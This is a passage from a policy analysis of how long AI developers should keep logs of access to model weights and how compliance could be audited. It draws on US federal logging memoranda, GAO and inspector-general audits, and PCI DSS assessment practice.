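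Those times apply only if the archive is online. NIST warns that an investigation can slow significantly if old logs must be loaded from tape or are stored where the analyst has no access. Neither federal memorandum sets a maximum time for retrieving old logs. A rule for model weights could require the developer to produce any requested day's records within 24 hours, and to test this every few months by restoring the records of a randomly chosen past day.

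FedScoop defends M-26-14's shorter periods by arguing that stored logs don't help a fast-moving investigation if analysts can't query them quickly. That is a good reason to make logs easier to search, but it doesn't justify deleting them after a year. An agency can leave its logs where they are and give analysts a central search tool, as CISA has done for years with a dashboard covering almost 100 agencies. M-26-14 also halves the searchable period, from 12 months to six.

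Immutable storage would protect the records from an intruder or employee who wanted to delete them early. The developer could lock its records of file reads, key releases and job approvals for 30 months as it wrote them. However, if a faulty program wrote a decryption key into the log, the developer could not remove it until the lock expired and would have to replace the key. The developer should therefore filter out secrets before it locks the records, and keep customers' conversations out of this storage.

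### Starting the clock when the weights are destroyed

Each retention period described so far starts when a system writes the log entry. A rule for weights could instead require the developer to keep access records for as long as the weights exist and for some time afterwards.

The difference would be large for a developer that keeps its old models. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models that it uses significantly within the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Someone could therefore still steal a model's weights long after the model was withdrawn from customers.

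Suppose the developer in the example made a similar commitment, served its model until December 2028 and then moved the weights to an archive. Under a 30-month rule, it could delete the last records of the model's service in June 2031. If a stolen copy turned up in 2032, investigators could compare it with the archived weights but would have no record of the two years in which 500 replicas had loaded them. A developer that plans to keep a model for decades has a weak case for deleting its access history after 30 months, particularly when that history costs little to store.

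There are good arguments on the other side:

- **The period might never end.** If a company never destroys the weights, it can never delete the records. These include information about employees' work, and privacy laws may limit how long a company can keep it.
- **Old weights usually lose value.** A model that was among the best in 2026 may be less capable than free models a few years later. A thief would then have little reason to steal it, and investigators would have less reason to study who had read it.
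- **Destruction is hard to define.** The developer might delete the main checkpoint but keep a backup, a compressed version or a fine-tuned model that contains most of the same parameters.
- **The rule could reward destroying evidence.** If the period ended as soon as the weights were gone, a developer with something to hide could destroy an old model in order to delete its records. The thief's copy would still exist.

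It is probably best to use both retention periods but require less detail after the first one ends. The developer would keep full records for 30 months from the date of each entry. After that, it would keep a summary of each job until a year after it had verifiably destroyed the last copy of the weights, including close derivatives. The summary would list the model, the account, the approval, the destination and the number of bytes read. The developer would also keep full records of any read it could not match to a job, since those are the most likely traces of a theft.

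Keeping a 1 KB summary of each of the 500 daily loads would add less than 200 MB a year while the model was in service and almost nothing once it was archived. The developer could replace employees' names with code numbers and store the key to the codes separately. It could also ask a regulator or auditor for permission to end the retention period early if the model had become less capable than models whose weights anyone can download. The EU's code of practice stops requiring its security measures at the same point.

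Nobody knows in 2026 when the developer will destroy the weights, so the developer could lock each summary in immutable storage for 30 months and extend the lock every year while any copy of the weights remains. If the lock expired because the developer forgot to extend it, the records could be deleted, but with automatic deletion turned off they would remain until someone deleted them.

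## How compliance is graded and checked by outsiders

Only PCI DSS gives outsiders a test for each logging rule. Under the federal memoranda, agencies grade themselves and auditors check some of the results, while SP 800-92 has no grades or checks. Neither the federal nor the PCI system has a strong record of compliance. Most agencies missed M-21-31's deadlines, and many companies that pass a PCI assessment fall out of compliance before the next one. A logging rule for model weights could still borrow PCI's test methods and M-21-31's right of access to logs. It would also need assessors who understand AI infrastructure and an enforcer as powerful as the card brands.

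| Document | Who grades compliance | Who else checks | Who can obtain logs | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-21-31 (withdrawn) | The agency | Federal auditors | CISA and the FBI, on request | None in the memorandum |
| M-26-14 | The agency | Federal auditors | CISA and the FBI, after a known or suspected compromise | None in the memorandum |
| PCI DSS | A qualified assessor or the company itself | Card brands and acquirers | The assessor, during the assessment | Up to card brands and acquirers |
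| SP 800-92 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | None |

### Self-assessment and inspectors general

M-21-31 gave agencies 60 days to assess their own logging and send OMB their plans for closing the gaps. M-26-14 also relies on self-assessment, but a system's overall grade is that of its weakest element. The five elements are the inventory, log coverage, alerts, retention and log management. Suppose the developer in the example reached Level 4 on the inventory, coverage and retention and Level 3 on alerts, but stored its logs unencrypted, which is Level 1 for log management. Its overall grade would be Level 1. Averaging the five levels would give 3.2 and hide the weakness in log management.

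Each federal agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor, evaluates the agency's security every year. The metrics are set out in the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from OMB and the inspectors general's council, CIGIE. They cover much more than logging and have five levels, from 1 to 5. Auditors use averages in their grading.

An average score can mislead, as it did at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce. OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) found that 19 of the 55 systems it examined had not reached EL1, the basic logging level, which was due by August 2022. The auditors gave OPM Level 2 for detecting and analysing incidents, where its goal was Level 5, and Level 4 for handling them. Its average for incident response was therefore Level 3, "Consistently Implemented",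 despite the gaps in logging.

OPM rejected the finding. It argued that the auditors were penalising it twice, because they had also told it to feed more logs into its SIEM software. It already fed in logs from its high-value and financial systems, and planned to add the rest by the end of fiscal year 2026. The auditors replied that EL1 had separate requirements, such as a time standard, and that OPM's plan to finish the work showed it was incomplete. The auditors have the better argument, but they too relied partly on OPM's word, because they did not have time to verify the reliability of its computer-generated data.

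A good overall security grade is weak evidence of good logging. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* rated the Environmental Protection Agency's whole security programme at Level 4 in July 2026. Two months earlier, the agency still had not given the Government Accountability Office (GAO) enough evidence that it met the federal logging requirements.

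### GAO's count of agencies

GAO made the only government-wide count of logging tiers discussed here. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reviewed documents, interviewed officials and analysed questionnaires from the main civilian agencies. As of August 2023, when all 23 should have reached EL3, only three had:

| Tier | Number of agencies |
|---|---|
| EL0 | 17 |
| EL1 | 3 |
| EL2 | 0 |
| EL3 | 3 |

Inspectors general gave nine of the 17 agencies at EL0 a Level 4 or 5 rating for incident response in the 2022 fiscal year. The all-or-nothing tiers could also make an agency look worse than it was. One official told GAO that an agency had completed 98 per cent of the EL1 requirements but was still at EL0.

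Agencies described several obstacles, some of which concerned incident response more broadly:

- **Staff:** Sixteen of 24 agencies needed more people to respond to incidents, and eight of 23 cited staffing as a problem for logging itself. One expected to have to triple the size of its team.
- **Technology:** Twelve agencies cited technical gaps or complications such as old systems, and 17 needed more storage. One was collecting 7 TB of logs a day and would have had to collect 70 TB.
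- **Money:** Seventeen agencies cited funding or resource constraints. One estimated that it would need more than nine years, or enough extra money to hire contractors.
- **Threat information:** Fourteen of 24 agencies had trouble with classified information about threats, and 13 said that the information they received was late or of poor quality.

The storage figures support OMB's cost argument more than the summary of GAO's findings suggests. An AI developer's log of file reads is small, so having enough staff to investigate alerts could be a more serious problem than storage.

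The successful agencies had advantages that a new rule could not quickly give others. Officials at the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work begun before M-21-31. The National Science Foundation credited close coordination with its SIEM supplier and better licences. According to Federal News Network, CISA and Microsoft tested free advanced logging with a few agencies in 2024 and eventually extended it to all agencies.

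GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging requirements. All 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026, and GAO's updates do not include a new count of agencies at each tier. The agencies may have made some progress by then, because GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has enough evidence to close it. GAO will now check what they have done under M-26-14. It can publicise a failure and report it to Congress, but it can't fine an agency or order it to comply.

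### The government's right to obtain logs

Under M-21-31, agencies had to give CISA and the FBI relevant logs on request, as far as the law allowed, even if no incident had occurred. CISA and the FBI set the deadlines and could require access in near real time.

M-26-14 limits this duty to cases of "known or suspected compromise of one or more Federal networks". The wording seems to let CISA ask one agency for logs after a break-in at another, which would help CISA follow an intruder who had attacked both. But the wording does not clearly let CISA request logs just to check that they exist. Agencies must meet CISA's and the FBI's deadlines only "to the greatest extent practicable".

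M-21-31's version is much better for model weights because it lets officials request logs at any time. If they could do so only after a suspected compromise, they could not request logs when a theft had gone unnoticed, and a developer that wanted to hide its own access would never report a suspicion. Under M-21-31's version, an official might ask for all records from 3 December 2026 and compare them with the cloud provider's traffic measurements.

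An official should request records from high-risk days as well as random ones. High-risk days include those just before a model's release and those on which a server sent out unusually large amounts of data. If the official requested only the records of 12 random days a year, the chance of picking a particular day that the developer had falsified would be about 3 per cent.

OMB can direct federal agencies to share their logs with other parts of the government, but a regulator would need a law or a contract to obtain a private developer's logs. The developer could also reasonably object that the logs reveal where it keeps its weights. A regulator that collected logs from several developers would be an attractive target for thieves, so officials should normally inspect the logs on the developer's premises and take away only what they need as evidence.

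### PCI's testing procedures

PCI SSC lists testing procedures beside every requirement. The assessor examines evidence such as settings and log files, observes people or systems at work, and interviews staff. For the 12-month retention rule, the assessor reads the company's policy, checks the settings and logs, and confirms that staff can immediately use the latest three months of logs.

Card brands and acquirers decide how a company must demonstrate compliance. Some companies need a Qualified Security Assessor, whose firm has signed an agreement with PCI SSC. The company normally chooses and pays its own assessor, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to be lenient. Other companies, typically smaller merchants, can complete a self-assessment questionnaire. In either case, the company submits a signed attestation to whoever requested the assessment.

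A control that the company only plans to introduce counts as "not in place". This rule would work well for AI developers, because they couldn't earn a good grade with a timetable like OPM's.

The test steps would need rewriting for weights. An assessor could use steps like these:

| Rule for weights | Examine | Observe | Ask staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log every read | Log settings on every machine that holds weights | Read a test file from a server chosen without notice, then find the entry | How does a new server get its logging software? |
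| Raise an alert within minutes | Alert settings and recent alerts | Load a test file without a job number and time the alert | What did you do after the last alert? |
| Keep records for 30 months | Deletion settings and the oldest entries | Retrieve the records of a day chosen by the assessor | Who can delete records early? |

PCI SSC lets assessors test a sample of systems, which would be risky here. Suppose 25 of the developer's 500 servers had no working logs. An assessor who tested 25 servers at random would have about a 27 per cent chance of missing all the faulty ones. If only one server was faulty, the chance of missing it would be 95 per cent. The assessor should run an automated test on all 500, which should be practical because they are nearly identical, and use interviews and observation for a smaller number.

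The results could also have two levels of secrecy. PCI SSC recognises that a company may treat its detailed assessment report as sensitive, but it does not consider the short attestation sensitive and expects service providers to share it with customers. An AI developer could similarly publish its attestation and give the full report only to a regulator.

### Meeting an objective by other means

PCI DSS gives companies two alternatives to following a requirement exactly. One is a compensating control, for a company with a documented technical or business reason it can't comply. The control must reduce the risk by other means, and an assessor must review it every year.

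A company can use the customized approach without such an obstacle. It designs its own control to meet the requirement's stated objective, and the assessor designs tests for that control. The control should provide at least as much security as the original requirement. PCI SSC intends this approach for companies that manage risk well, and warns that it takes more work and documentation.

Allowing a developer to meet a rule's objective by a different method could be useful for model weights because the technology changes quickly. For example, PCI DSS requires a daily log review, and the objective is to identify suspicious activity "quickly" to minimise its impact. A developer could improve on the daily review by using software that matches every read to an approved job within five minutes.

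The wording of the objective determines how much freedom the company has. "Quickly" sets no time limit, so a lenient assessor could accept a weak substitute. The retention objective repeats the 12-month minimum, so a company can't use the customized approach to keep logs for only six months. A rule for model weights should put the essential figures in its objectives, such as alerts within five minutes and records for 30 months.

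### How well companies comply with PCI DSS

The best-known figures on PCI compliance come from Verizon, a telecommunications company that also runs one of the largest PCI assessment businesses. Verizon's interim assessments, carried out between a company's annual ones, check whether the company has kept its controls working. In 2013, Verizon reported that 92.5 per cent of organisations failed them. The failure rate had fallen to 80 per cent in its 2015 report, according to Digital Transactions.

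Full PCI compliance fell from 55.4 per cent in 2016 to 52.5 per cent in 2017, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. It was down to 27.9 per cent in Verizon's 2020 report, according to Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report key insights* (2024) uses a different measure. Only about half of the organisations surveyed could sustain regular testing of their networks and applications, and about half could sustain secure systems and software.

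Verizon's figures may not represent all businesses that take cards. They came from a database of about 2,400 assessment reports, growing by about 400 a year, on organisations that had all used Verizon's assessors, so small shops that assess themselves are probably missing. In Verizon's 2018 report, compliance ranged from 77.8 per cent in IT services to 38.5 per cent in hospitality, so a change in its mix of customers could also move the average. Verizon sells help with compliance, so it benefits when businesses worry about these numbers.

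Even so, the figures are a reason not to rely on an annual assessment. Verizon described an assessment as proof only that the assessed company could demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the sample checked. An AI developer's systems probably change faster than a shop's, so the automated parts of its assessment should run every day.

The evidence on logging at breached companies is more striking but harder to interpret. According to eWeek, Verizon reported in 2018 that only 8.4 per cent of organisations with a confirmed breach of card data had Requirement 10 in place at the time. It would be easy to conclude that poor logging leads to breaches, but there are several other possible explanations:

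- An organisation with poor logging may also have weak passwords and old software, which let the intruder in.
- Requirement 10 has many parts, so an organisation may have failed because of one small omission.
- Investigators examine a breached company more closely than an assessor examines a healthy one.
- Confirmed breaches are not a random sample. Some companies with poor logs may never discover a breach, so the true share of breached companies without good logging could be even higher.

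The figure is also eight years old and predates the current version of the standard. It suggests that investigators often find inadequate logging after a breach, but it does not measure how many breaches better logging would prevent.

### Who could penalise an AI developer

The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard but plays no part in enforcing it, as its chief technology officer explained in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*. The card brands enforce it, usually through the merchant's bank. A merchant that refuses to comply may face fines or higher fees and could eventually lose the ability to take cards, which for many shops would be worse than the cost of logging.

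No organisation has comparable power over how frontier developers log access to weights. California can penalise developers for breaking the frameworks they publish, but developers choose how much to promise about logging. The case for a stronger enforcer rests partly on M-21-31. The memorandum set deadlines but no penalties, and despite public audits, most agencies were still at EL0 a year after they should have reached EL1. Penalties would not have solved every problem, though, because many agencies lacked the staff and money to comply.

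Contracts could supply some of this pressure without a new law, as they do for PCI DSS. A cloud company could require a developer to pass an annual assessment before renting it servers, and a government department could do the same before buying access to a model. But neither may want to lose the deal. Customers tend to care more about their own data than about the developer's weights, so they might not insist on good records of who had read the weights.

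Insurers have a more direct interest if they cover the cost of a theft. They could charge a developer less if its logs had been tested, or refuse to pay if it had switched logging off. But there are few known thefts of frontier models, so insurers have little data for setting prices. An ordinary policy would also cover mainly the developer's own losses, not the harm to other people.

A regulator could consider that wider harm. New York's new office might eventually do part of this job, although it is unclear whether it can require logs. The best arrangement would probably pair private assessors, who would do the technical work, with a regulator that can impose penalties. To reduce the conflict of interest in PCI's system, the regulator could choose the assessor and have the developer pay.

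### Finding people who can assess AI systems

A payment-card assessor knows how to check log settings, clocks and staff permissions, but may not know how a serving cluster loads a model, where a training run leaves its checkpoints or how to recognise a compressed copy. Such an assessor could approve excellent logs for the central store and overlook copies of the weights held elsewhere.

Training enough specialists would be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If ten companies each had one assessment a year, assessors would have only ten to learn from, whereas Verizon alone was adding roughly 400 to its database. Many people with the right knowledge also work for the developers or their cloud providers, so they may not be independent.

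A practical first step would be to pair a payment-card or federal auditor with an AI infrastructure engineer. The auditor could test the ordinary security controls while the engineer looked for copies of the weights and access routes that the logs missed. The engineer should not have worked recently for the developer being assessed. A regulator could employ a few such engineers itself and send them to every developer, which would give them more experience than if each company hired a different firm.
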